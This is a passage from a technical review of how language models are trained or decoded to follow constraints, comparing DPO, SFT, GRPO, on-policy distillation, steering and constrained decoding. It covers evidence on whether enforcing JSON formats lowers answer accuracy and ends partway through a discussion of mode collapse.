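1. **Find directions.** Run the model on 1,024 instructions with opposite system prompts, such as "You are an honest assistant" and "You are a dishonest assistant". At each layer, take the difference between the two hidden states and extract the main direction in which these differences vary. Repeat for harmlessness, helpfulness and a general standard.
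2. **Collect instructions.** Give the model only the formatting that comes before a user's message, so that it makes up the message itself. From a million of these, keep the 100,000 whose hidden states align best with one of the directions.
3. **Write two responses.** Add a small multiple of that direction to the middle layers to get the chosen response, and subtract an even smaller one to get the rejected response.
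4. **Train** with DPO for one pass.

This takes two responses per instruction and no ranking. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, and the cost of making the data for Llama:

| Source of the pairs | Llama3 8B | Qwen2 7B | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 5.6 | 10.0 | – |
| Five samples, ranked by a reward model | 16.5 | 17.2 | $270 |
| Self-Rewarding: the model ranks its own samples | 16.0 | 16.5 | $287 |
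| Self-Refine: a revision against an earlier draft | 18.4 | 17.4 | $210 |
| ICON² | 23.2 | 20.0 | $149 |

The paper's headline saving is 48.1% relative to Self-Rewarding, but only 29% relative to Self-Refine, the strongest competing method. Much of ICON²'s lead in quality seems to come from the instructions. When Chen and colleagues used the same 20,000 filtered instructions for both methods, steered pairs scored 18.0 and ranked samples scored 16.0. In smaller runs with 3- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, ICON² beat Self-Refine by less than half a point.

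The method also shows how closely the families are related. Call the two steered distributions $p^+$ and $p^-$. The reward that best explains the labels is $\log(p^+/p^-)$, and putting it into the formula for $\pi^*$ gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p^+(y\mid x)}{p^-(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

This is the DExperts formula for whole responses, with $1/\beta$ as the strength of control. Chen and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$, a strength of 10, although one pass of training probably doesn't get near that strength. The target is only as good as the steering, because nobody checks that the chosen response is better. The researchers tested broad qualities, not specific constraints, so it is unclear whether a direction for "add no facts" would work.

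### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation skips the labels. The student model writes a response, and a teacher gives its own next-token distribution at every position in it. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. This is the reverse direction again, and *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes it as reinforcement learning with a separate reward of $\log(\pi_T/\pi_\theta)$ for each token, whereas GRPO has only one score per response.

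The teacher could be the student itself with a decoding-time controller attached. In the earlier example of Bayes' theorem, a student without the controller would at first earn log(0.66/0.30), or +0.79, for writing "two" and −1.97 for writing "cool". Training would continue until the student no longer needed the controller. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), the teacher's prompt instead includes guidance that the student's prompt lacks. A shop could use this method to make "add no facts" a default, but a word limit that changes with each request would still have to be in the prompt. The same training can also produce a controller. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) includes versions that freeze the student's weights and train only a small steering module.

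The student's own writing limits what it can learn. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the loss hardly penalises a student for never trying some good responses. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) reports that the feedback also becomes less reliable further into a response. Once the student has invented a handle, for example, the teacher has to predict how a text containing it continues.

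One popular version doesn't preserve the 3-to-1 ratio even in theory. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies a teacher that is the same model with one of its own correct responses in the prompt. In the kettle example, that response opens with the capacity three times out of four, and the teacher gives higher probability to text that resembles it. Suppose the teacher gives the capacity-first description a probability of 0.85 and the other faithful description 0.05 when the prompt contains the capacity-first one, and 0.40 and 0.50 when it contains the other. The best student then produces the capacity-first description about 8 times as often as the other.

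In a simulation with two equally rewarded groups of actions, GRPO covered both groups whenever it had a KL penalty. Self-distillation settled on whichever group the starting model slightly preferred, no matter how strong the penalty was.

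## Which family keeps constraints best on the same task?

In experiments on the same task, the three families' compliance rates have differed by as much as 95 percentage points, and the family that complied most often has varied between experiments. In theory, they should comply about equally often, because all three can come close to the same output distribution.

### Two words in one sentence

*Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (Mahesh, 2025) reports the most direct comparison of the three families. Its task comes from research on gender stereotypes. A model completes an opening such as "The nurse was" in 8 to 15 words, and the sentence must contain at least one of ten "agentic" words, such as "confident" or "bold", and at least one of ten "communal" words, such as "caring" or "loyal". The prompt never mentions these two kinds of word, so the model must learn the rule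 in training or a decoder must enforce it.

For SFT, Mahesh made 750 examples by filling 18 sentence templates with words from the two lists. For DPO, he made 750 pairs, each with one sentence that contains both kinds of word and one that doesn't. He trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each dataset in three separate runs. Ctrl-G, the decoder that combines an automaton with a hidden Markov model, enforced the rule on GPT-2 Large, a much older and smaller model.

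| Method | Sentences with both kinds of word | Different word pairs used, out of 100 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 99.87% | 100 | 68 |
| DPO | 4.5% | 24 | 77 |
| Ctrl-G | 100% | 13 | 30 |

Ctrl-G's perfect score follows from how it works. Its poor variety probably comes more from the settings than from the method, because Mahesh ran it with beam search, which keeps returning the most probable phrases ("confident and caring", "confident and friendly"), while the Llama models sampled at random. Its low perplexity overstates its fluency, because GPT-2 both generated the text and scored it.

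SFT produced all 100 word pairs, but this is less impressive than it looks. Each pair appears 7.5 times on average in the 750 training examples, so if the templates drew words at random, the model almost certainly saw every pair in training. It had to apply the pattern to five occupations that were missing from training, but never to new words.

The DPO run was at a disadvantage because it used a quarter of SFT's learning rate and skipped the usual first stage of SFT on the task. Two thirds of its sentences contained neither kind of word, so the model seems to have barely learned the task rather than half learned it. Mahesh gives no score for Llama 3.1 8B before training on the task. But three other models without that training, including GPT-4o, never produced both kinds of word in one sentence, so the DPO run's 4.5% may be an improvement.

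### Can a comparison express "both"?

Mahesh draws a much stronger conclusion, that preference learning cannot teach a logical conjunction (a requirement that two things hold at once). Mahesh argues that a comparison shows only which of two texts is better, never what a text must contain, and extends this to every method based on pairs, including reinforcement learning from human preferences.

This can't be true of the objective, because a reward can be any function of the text. For the word task, it could be 1 when both kinds of word appear and 0 otherwise. Suppose the untrained model writes such a sentence once in 1,000 tries, and $\beta$ is 0.1, as in the DPO run. The formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies the probability of those sentences by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and after all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, about 96% of sentences contain both kinds of word. The same reward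 also fits the training pairs, since every chosen sentence scores 1 and every rejected one scores 0.

A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. As Mahesh points out, a model can lower the DPO loss by making balanced sentences slightly more likely while still writing mostly unbalanced ones. This is a weakness of learning from a fixed set of pairs. The model would hardly ever have written the chosen sentences itself. The paper's example of a rejected sentence, "ambitious and driven to create bold structures", has agentic words but no communal ones. If the other rejected sentences are similar, no pair trained the model to prefer a balanced sentence to a neutral one, and it wrote mostly neutral sentences. Making the rejected sentences less likely is enough to widen the margin, and through likelihood displacement the lost probability can go to neutral text.

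Other experiments with DPO don't show it failing when a prompt combines several constraints. In the STAIF tests, DPO beat SFT on all three benchmarks when both were trained on the same dataset. Pyatkin and colleagues built pairs in which the chosen response met all the constraints and the rejected one missed at least one. Training on these pairs raised Tülu 3's scores on IFEval and IFBench by 4 to 5 points each. In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), which averages four runs per method, the untrained model met every constraint in 52.7% of IFEval prompts, the SFT version in 52.3% and the DPO version in 54.9%. All seven preference and reward methods in that comparison beat the untrained model, though the gains were small.

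*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest counterexample. Its method, POLPO, learns from comparisons alone. One response beats another if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more. In the word task, a sentence with only "confident" would beat a neutral one and lose to one with "confident and caring", but POLPO wouldn't rank it against a sentence with only "caring". POLPO takes these comparisons from the model's own samples and raises the probability that all of them hold. With only one comparison, its loss is the same as DPO's.

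POLPO was tested on a toy problem in which a very small model fills in a program for the counting game FizzBuzz. The program must print "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and it must pass 60 checks. On three versions of the problem, with five runs each, POLPO reached a 90% chance of passing all 60 checks in every run, after about 100,000 sampled programs. GRPO with the all-or-nothing reward, which gets no training signal from a group in which every program fails, never reached that level within 512,000 samples. GRPO with partial credit reached it in 7 of the 15 runs.

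In the version with the numbers 3 and 11, partial credit led to programs that passed 98% of the checks on average but almost never passed the check for 33, the one input divisible by both. So the model learned the conjunction from the comparisons but not from the scalar reward. Results from a toy model don't show how well POLPO works on ordinary text, but they are enough to refute the general claim.

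### GAPO and its baselines

Gu and colleagues compared seven training methods. Their own method, GAPO, keeps each response fixed and edits the prompt so that the response no longer complies. For the kettle, the edited prompt might give the capacity as 1.5 litres or require the response to mention the colour.

GAPO then trains two models against each other, an idea from image generation known as a generative adversarial network. One is the language model. The other is a small reward model with 0.4 billion parameters, which reads the prompt and response together and estimates whether they match. Training goes like this:

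1. **Warm-up.** The reward model learns to score a response 1 with its original prompt and 0 with the edited one.
2. **Reward model's turn.** The language model answers the original prompts. The reward model trains on the same data as before and also learns to score these new answers 0.
3. **Language model's turn.** PPO trains the language model to earn higher scores.
4. **Repeat.** Steps 2 and 3 alternate, so the reward model becomes harder to satisfy as the language model improves.

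The edited prompts keep the reward model from ignoring the constraints. In the second step, the language model's answer gets a 0 even if it complies perfectly, so the reward model also learns how the answers differ from the reference responses, which GPT-4 models wrote. The language model learns to remove those differences, which makes GAPO partly a form of imitation.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

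| Training | IFEval, instructions followed (%) | Product descriptions, human score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 45 |
| SFT | 78.3 | 60 |
| DPO | 33.3 | 0 |
| SimPO | 30.6 | 0 |
| ORPO | 33.9 | 0 |
| KTO | 54.4 | 49 |
| PPO | 75.6 | 81 |
| GAPO | 83.9 | 89 |

The IFEval test had only 108 prompts. Judging by the scores for each category, these contained 180 instructions and Gu and colleagues counted each one separately, so GAPO's lead over SFT is ten instructions. The human scores are a better test of whether a model can meet several requirements at once, because a description earned its point only if it used every fact and added no others. PPO, whose reward model learns from preference data, did this 81% of the time and SFT 60%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that preference learning can't teach two requirements at once.

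It also makes the zeros for DPO, SimPO and ORPO look suspicious. The paper describes its rejected data as mismatched pairs, in which the original response follows an edited prompt. DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers adapted the data. They can't have used the same response as both chosen and rejected for one prompt, because the two terms of the loss would have cancelled and the model wouldn't have changed.

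DPO probably had to make each response more likely after the original prompt and less likely after the edited one. This breaks DPO's derivation, where $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels only because both responses share a prompt. It also creates an extreme risk of likelihood displacement. The two prompts may differ by a single number, so training that makes a good kettle description less likely after one will probably make it less likely after the other. KTO doesn't need pairs, so it can use mismatched data, and it didn't collapse.

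The data are a more likely cause of DPO's poor results than the learning rate. On IFEval, Gu and colleagues trained DPO at 200 times the learning rate that Pyatkin and colleagues used for it, which may have worsened its results. But on the product descriptions the two rates were the same, and DPO still scored 0.

Gu and colleagues also trained PPO and GAPO on ordinary pairs, with two responses to one prompt. With 6,600 training samples, an automatic grader gave PPO 78.5 and GAPO 82.9, compared with 70.1 for SFT. Using edited prompts raised PPO's score to 89.4 and GAPO's to 95.4. The grader was the same type of model as GAPO's own reward model, which may have helped GAPO a little. They don't report training DPO on ordinary pairs, a test that would have shown whether DPO failed because of the method or the data.

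### What the model can already do

Comparisons from 2026 suggest that the best training method depends a lot on how often the model complies before training. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tested whether models follow a supplied text when it contradicts what they learned earlier, which is close to the ban on outside facts in the kettle example. DPO helped most and was nearly perfect on questions like those in its training data. SFT on conflicting examples gained about 6 points, and GRPO gained little. GRPO learns only from the model's own outputs, and these rarely contained the answer from the text. The paper limits its conclusion about GRPO to models that rarely give such answers before training.

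The word task would have been hard for GRPO for the same reason. If a model complies once in 1,000 tries, a group of 16 responses has less than a 2% chance of containing a success. SFT doesn't have this problem because it trains on successful examples that someone else supplies.

*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with SFT on the model's own verified answers, using a counting task and the same prompts and verifier for Qwen3-4B-Base. GRPO scored 8.4 to 10.9 points higher. Repeating the cycle of sampling and fine-tuning three times closed only about 30% of the largest gap. One possible reason is that GRPO also learns from failed attempts, which this kind of SFT discards. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and success criterion before training, and one prediction, that hand-picked prompts would help SFT, was wrong. This makes the result more credible than most, although it covers only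 one artificial task.

There is little evidence on larger models. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) compares SFT and DPO on logical reasoning that a solver program can check, using models of up to 27 billion parameters. At 4 billion parameters, both versions solved the same 7,213 problems, while the DPO version alone solved another 25 and the SFT version alone another 8. At 27 billion, DPO raised the rate of verified correct answers by 4.6 points over SFT. In this study, DPO mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

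### Older control systems on equal terms

Developers of decoding-time controllers have usually tested them with their own prompts and classifiers. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2025) reran 12 systems on the same four sets of prompts and averaged the results from three classifiers. They searched for systems in September 2023, so the study provides little evidence about current models.

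The table leaves out C BART, which controls only keywords. Prior CTG, DisCup and Multi CTG use learned prefixes, as in prefix tuning. The Llama and Falcon scores are for a plain request without examples.

| System | How it controls the text | Sentiment | Topic | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | Learned prefix | 92.6 | 84.3 | 53.9 |
| DisCup | Learned prefix | 91.5 | – | – |
| Multi CTG | Learned prefix | – | – | 12.5 |
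| CTRL | Labels in pre-training | – | 40.6 | – |
| GeDi | Decoding | 91.2 | 84.0 | – |
| PPLM | Decoding | 73.8 | 72.1 | 51.9 |
| BOLT | Decoding | 63.6 | – | – |
| CAT-PAW | Decoding | 61.1 | 62.0 | – |
| DExperts | Decoding | 50.4 | – | – |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Prompt | 90.7 | 55.6 | 48.4 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | Prompt | 79.8 | 45.9 | 29.3 |
| Guessing | – | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |

Neither training nor decoding keeps constraints better overall. GeDi does about as well as the best learned prefixes, but other decoding systems do far worse. The topic scores for PPLM and CAT-PAW cover only science and technology, which was the easiest topic for every system.

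DExperts scored no better than guessing, almost certainly because of a set-up mistake. The appendix lists its control strength, $\alpha$, as 0, which turns the ratio between expert and anti-expert in the DExperts formula into 1, so the system produces ordinary GPT-2 text. Multi CTG may have had a similar problem, because it scored exactly what a system would score if the request had no effect on its output, on sentiment, on topic and on both together.

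This matters for the study's main conclusion, that published results tend to overstate control. Lorandi and Belz could compare eight scores with the original papers, and five were lower in the new test, partly because each original team relied on a single classifier and classifiers disagree. One gave GeDi 97.6 for sentiment and another gave it 81.0. But the largest drop by far was for DExperts, from 95.4 to 50.5. Without DExperts, four scores fell and three rose, the average new score is 1.5 points higher than the average original one, and the correlation between old and new scores rises from 0.31 to about 0.74. The study is therefore weak evidence that published scores are inflated, though the case for shared tests is still good.

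A better-supported finding is that average accuracy overstates how often a method meets several constraints at once. Prior CTG got the sentiment right 85.5% of the time and the topic 64.9%, an average of 75.2%, but it got both right in only 53.9% of texts. Similarly, when asked for four keywords such as "router", "Linux", "keyboard" and "server", BOLT used at least one of them 99% of the time but all four only 27% of the time. Llama 2 and Falcon also used all four less than 30% of the time. C BART, a model fine-tuned to build a sentence by inserting and replacing words, always used all four, though its text was less fluent than Llama 2's.

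### Prompting against the controllers

Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialised systems consistently beat prompted models. For sentiment, however, Llama 2 was within two points of the best system, and the prompts were very basic. Adding two examples to the prompt lowered Llama 2's score from 90.7 to 82.1. The gap on topics may partly reflect the grading, because the classifiers that graded topic were trained on AG News, a news dataset that GeDi's developers had also used.

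Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, had reached the opposite conclusion. They tested prompting and controllers on the same models of about 7 billion parameters and paid people to rate the results out of 10. With Mistral's instruction-tuned model, a plain request for positive text scored 8.11. FUDGE scored 7.49, and NeuroLogic, a decoder that drafts a continuation for each candidate word, scored 7.53. For world news, the request scored 7.89 and the best controller 7.21. The gaps were small on some other tasks, and each rating rests on at most 50 prompts. None of their nine methods and baselines combined a request with a controller.

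This comparison is fairer because it uses the same model for both approaches. It suggests that much of the apparent value of early controllers came from testing them on models that couldn't follow instructions. By 2024, prompting had become the baseline that other methods had to beat for controlling tone and topic.

Both methods were much more reliable at producing an exact number of sentences than an exact number of words or verbs. When asked for exactly ten words, the prompted model complied 14% of the time and NeuroLogic 9%. Neither ever produced exactly two verbs. When asked for exactly two sentences, NeuroLogic complied every time and the prompted model 92% of the time. The study did not test constrained decoding, which could have enforced the ten-word limit with a simple automaton.

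## Does enforcing a format make answers worse?

Constrained decoding can guarantee that a shop's database receives a valid record, but that is much less useful if the constraint makes the answer in the record less accurate. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether it does. Some blame the mask, which blocks forbidden tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest, while others blame the request for a format, which can change what a model writes even when nothing enforces the format.

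### How the dispute began

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five models on school mathematics, keeping track of shuffled objects, and joining the last letters of four names. They compared free text with three ways of getting JSON: asking for it, switching on the provider's JSON mode, and letting the model answer freely before converting its answer. Accuracy generally fell as the restriction tightened, but converting afterwards was almost as accurate as free text.

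Claude 3 Haiku solved 86.5% of the mathematics problems in free text but only 23.4% when the prompt specified the JSON fields. However, 60% of those JSON answers could not be parsed, which could explain nearly all of the drop. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 76.0% to 49.3% with almost no parsing errors, so its drop is better evidence that the format affected the answers.

Field order was part of the problem. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it gave an answer before working it out. On classification tasks, JSON mode often matched or beat free text.

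In *Say What You Mean* (2024), Kurt objected that the prompts weren't equivalent. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. With better prompts on the same three tasks, Llama 3 8B scored 1 to 4 points higher with enforced structure than without it. However, 4 points on the last-letter test is only six questions, and Kurt works for .txt, which makes software for constrained decoding. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, an independent commentary, finds the rebuttal compelling but still concludes that structure can lower accuracy.

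Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with a newer OpenAI feature that enforces an exact set of fields. The model solved 94.6% of the mathematics problems in free text, 87.2% when the prompt asked for a format and 91.7% when the format was enforced. Enforcing the format also scored slightly higher than only asking for it on the other two tasks. These differences are small compared with the variation between prompts, but they don't suggest that the mask was the main problem.

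### Separating the request from the mask

Lee and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it with a mask. They had six open models and four commercial ones answer the same questions in free text, then with a prompt that asked for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and then with the same prompt plus a mask. The drop in answer quality from the first condition to the second is due to the request, and any further drop is due to the mask.

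The tests of open models covered 72 combinations of model, reasoning task and format. The format had a statistically significant effect in 39 of them, and in 36 of those 39 the prompt alone was enough to produce it. Asking for the format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered it by 1.6. The mask also raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92%.

Some losses were larger than those averages. For competition mathematics in JSON, the scores of the six open models work out to a loss of 6.6 points from the request and another 4.3 from the mask. SmolLM3-3B, the smallest model, lost 11.9 points without the mask and 22.8 with it.

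Grading can exaggerate the loss. Lee and colleagues first used a program to check the mathematics answers, and it missed many correct ones wrapped in markup. When they switched to a judge model, the average loss on mathematics shrank from 10.1 points to 6.6.

Most of the recent commercial models lost little or nothing when asked for a format. Without a mask, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano averaged 1 to 3 points higher with a format than in free text, while the older GPT-5-nano lost 5. The mask was harmless for JSON too, but with other grammars GPT-5.4-nano's mathematics score fell sharply, by 59 points for XML and 29 for LaTeX. It would fill the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained it to produce JSON under a mask and that the skill didn't carry over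 to other formats.

Merely asking for a format can make answers worse, apparently because models skip some of the working. In the open models, 71% of structured answers were shorter than the free-text answers to the same questions, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length changed most.

### When a mask can't lower accuracy

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of constraint. A format constraint fixes the structure, such as a JSON record with an "answer" field. A validity constraint also rules out impossible answers, for example by requiring a whole number. A reasoning constraint restricts how the model works towards its answer.

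They prove that under certain conditions the first two can't reduce expected accuracy. Fix the prompt $x$ and the reasoning $R$ that the model has already written, and let $y^*$ be the correct answer. If the rule allows $y^*$, its probability under the mask is

$$q(y^*\mid x,R)=\frac{p(y^*\mid x,R)}{\prod_t Z_t}\ \ge\ p(y^*\mid x,R),$$

because each $Z_t$, the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$, is at most 1. In the earlier example, masking raised the probability of the correct record `{"watts": 2200}` from 11% to 80%.

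The same example shows how much depends on the scoring. Without the mask, the model usually began with "The" or "Sure", and many of those responses would probably have given the right wattage in a sentence. They count as wrong in the proof because a program that expects a record can't read them. That is reasonable for the shop's database, but the theorem therefore covers only answers that are both correct and readable by the program. It doesn't establish whether the mask makes the model worse at finding the answer.

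Holding the reasoning fixed also leaves out the common case where the record has a "reason" field. The mask is then active while the model works through the problem, so it can change the reasoning as well as the answer, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is indeterminate. Holding the prompt fixed leaves out the harm done by asking for the format.

The rule must also allow every response that the developer would accept. Many models wrap JSON in Markdown code fences. If the shop's software accepts those fences but the mask forbids them, the mask blocks acceptable responses and the proof no longer applies.

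The formula does give a limit on how much masking can lower accuracy. Masking never lowers the probability of a valid output, so it can only move probability that the model had given to invalid ones. If 5% of the unmasked outputs are invalid, masking can't lower accuracy by more than 5 percentage points, even if invalid outputs that contain the right answer count as correct.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models, using one of them only to extract answers from other models' reasoning. Constrained decoding generally matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and expected format were the same. Here are three models' scores on the last-letter task. "Free first" means the model reasoned in ordinary text and wrote only its answer in JSON.

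| Model and place for reasoning | No mask | Format rule | Format and validity rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, inside JSON | 0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, free first | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, inside JSON | 75.6 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, free first | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, inside JSON | 23.1 | 86.7 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, free first | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |

The format rule made no difference where the model already wrote readable JSON. Qwen3.5-9B probably rose from 23.1 to 86.7 because more of its answers were readable, not because it reasoned better. The validity rule, which required exactly four letters, did correct some answers. For example, one model listed the letters o, y, a and a in its working but answered "oya". With the rule, it answered "oyaa".

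Constraining how a model reasons is riskier. Forcing the response to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition by 6.6 points.

### Evidence against the mask

Reddy and colleagues argue that the mask itself does serious harm because its distortions add up. They show that the KL divergence of the masked distribution from the original one is

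$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Big[\sum_t\log\frac{1}{Z_t}\Big].$$

Every step at which the model favors a token that the format forbids adds to the sum. For the wattage record, the sum is about 2.0, and 1.2 of that comes from forcing the model to open with a brace instead of "The" or "Sure". On this account, a long run of forced brackets and field names makes answers worse because the model has to continue a text that it would hardly ever have produced on its own.

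A large divergence doesn't necessarily mean a worse answer, though. The paper's bound limits the fall in expected accuracy to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. At a divergence of 2, that limit is 100 percentage points, which rules out no loss of accuracy, so the experiments are more informative than the bound.

Reddy and colleagues also compared a plain prompt, a prompt that asked for JSON, and the same JSON prompt with a mask, and got nearly the opposite result from Lee and colleagues. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise attributes the larger loss to the mask, but finds that this loss varies greatly between models. The losses below are in percentage points, and a negative loss is a gain.

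| Study and setting | Loss from the request | Further loss from the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, six open models, all tasks and formats | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Lee and colleagues, same models, mathematics in JSON | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Reddy and colleagues, six models, mathematics in JSON | 3.1 | 19.7 |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models*, three models, JSON | −5.7 to 3.4 | 1.2 (Qwen3-8B), 4.4 (gpt-oss-20b), 25.3 (Llama 3.1 8B) |

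The studies roughly agree that requesting a format lowers scores by a few points at most, except on mathematics in JSON. They disagree mainly about the effect of the mask, and the age of the models may partly explain why. Reddy and colleagues used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models from 2024, and the largest loss in the last row also came from a 2024 model. Newer models have probably been trained on more JSON, so the mask would change less of their output.

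Differences in grading may explain some of the rest. The masked scores behind the 19.7-point loss are identical to the paper's strict scores, which count only correct answers in valid JSON. The unmasked scores appear to count correct answers in any form. On the strict measure, the mask did about as well as the request alone on the same problems, from 0.4 points worse to 3.4 points better.

Very small models are a harder case. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on simple synthetic tasks. A mask that allowed only a bare answer in JSON raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were both correct and valid fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%, so accuracy would have changed little for software that needs valid JSON. But the share that were valid but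 wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. These errors are harder to catch, because a program can reject a broken record and ask again, but a format check won't detect a wrong answer in a valid record.

The effect also depended on the model. SmolLM2-1.7B became more accurate under the mask because it was so bad at writing JSON without one.

In Ray's most striking result, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn meeting requests into calendar records. It got 91.5% of the records right without a mask and 48.0% with one. Nearly all the extra errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Yet every unmasked record was already valid, so by the limit above, a mask that removed only invalid tokens could hardly have changed anything. The software's rule may have been narrower than the validity check, for example by fixing the order of the fields, or the prompts may have differed. The prompt printed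 in the paper doesn't list the required fields, although the model supplied all of them without a mask. The result is a good reason to test a set-up before relying on it, but weak evidence that masking in general makes answers worse.

### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

Both sides of the dispute recommend much the same remedy, which is to let the model write out its reasoning before it gives the answer. Suppose the shop wants to state how many full 250 ml cups the kettle can fill. If the response must be `{"cups": …}`, the model has to choose the number immediately. If it can first write that 1,700 divided by 250 is 6.8, "6" is then easy to predict. A language model does part of its computation by writing intermediate steps and reading them back, which it can't do in a record with no room for them. Lee and colleagues cite a proof that models limited to a finite set of outputs, without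 room for reasoning, can solve only a restricted class of problems.

Reddy and colleagues call their version draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model writes a free draft, then it or a smaller model turns the draft into a record under the mask. After a draft that ends "so it fills six cups", both the opening brace and the number 6 are much more likely, so the mask has less to change. Averaged over six models and four datasets, accuracy rose from 32.9% with ordinary masking to 43.5%. On school mathematics, it rose from 15% to 39% for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 86% to 95% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The advantage shrank but didn't disappear when both methods had the same total number of tokens.

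The accuracy of the draft limits the accuracy of the final answer. In the four models tested for this, a wrong draft led to a correct record at most 3.3% of the time, and 16% to 27% of correct drafts still led to a wrong final answer.

Converting answers afterwards went better for Lee and colleagues, who had the model answer in free text and then reformat the answer in a second call. Compared with answering directly in the format, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and lowered it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. The reformatted answers often scored higher than the original free text, so the second call must sometimes have done more than reformat, perhaps by stating an answer clearly enough for the grader to find it.

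Models that can reason before their visible answer don't need the second call. When Lee and colleagues turned on reasoning for both formatted and free-text answers, the two were mostly within 2 points of each other in accuracy. Reasoning raised the accuracy of formatted answers by 9.2 points on average, although it lowered accuracy significantly in 11 of the 72 combinations.

*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposes switching partway through a single response. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and then the mask applies. The "free first" rows in the earlier table use this method. Llama 3 8B scored 71.0 with its reasoning outside the record and 2.0 with it inside, but Qwen3-8B did slightly better with everything inside.

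For writing, the remedy only partly works. Asking for LaTeX lowered the quality scores of the five models that Lee and colleagues tested by 5 to 16 points. Removing the markup before judging usually made little difference, so the prose itself was worse. Writing first and adding the markup in a second call recovered more than half of the loss for most models. Reasoning beforehand didn't eliminate the loss and sometimes increased it.

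## What else changes when a model is trained to obey?

Fine-tuning a model to write valid JSON changes the same weights it uses to write poems, recall facts and refuse dangerous requests. This can cause side effects that a compliance rate doesn't measure. Trained models tend to give less varied answers, can lose skills they already had, and sometimes pick up behaviour that nobody meant to teach.

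### Why rewarded text becomes repetitive

Most constraints allow many good answers. In the kettle example, the reference model opened with the capacity three times as often as with the guarantee. $\pi^*$ kept that ratio because both versions earned the same reward, but real training often increases it.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, point out that a model can get the highest possible reward by giving one response every time, even when others are just as good. Training also reinforces the more common response more often, because it appears in more samples, and so its lead grows. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the KL penalty as only offsetting this pressure, and developers have to tune the penalty carefully. The paper instead proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the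 outcome, so that a rare success counts for more than a common one.

A weak penalty also magnifies small differences in reward. If a judge scores the capacity-first description 0.1 higher, the odds in its favour under $\pi^*$ are 8 to 1 with $\beta=0.1$ and 22 to 1 with $\beta=0.05$. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that under common settings the target distribution is itself concentrated, whichever direction of KL divergence the penalty uses.

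The preference labels may add to the problem. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people prefer familiar text even when a less familiar answer is equally good, which they call typicality bias. Leaving out a noise term, they write the reward as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the response's real quality and $\alpha$ the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for $\pi^*$ gives

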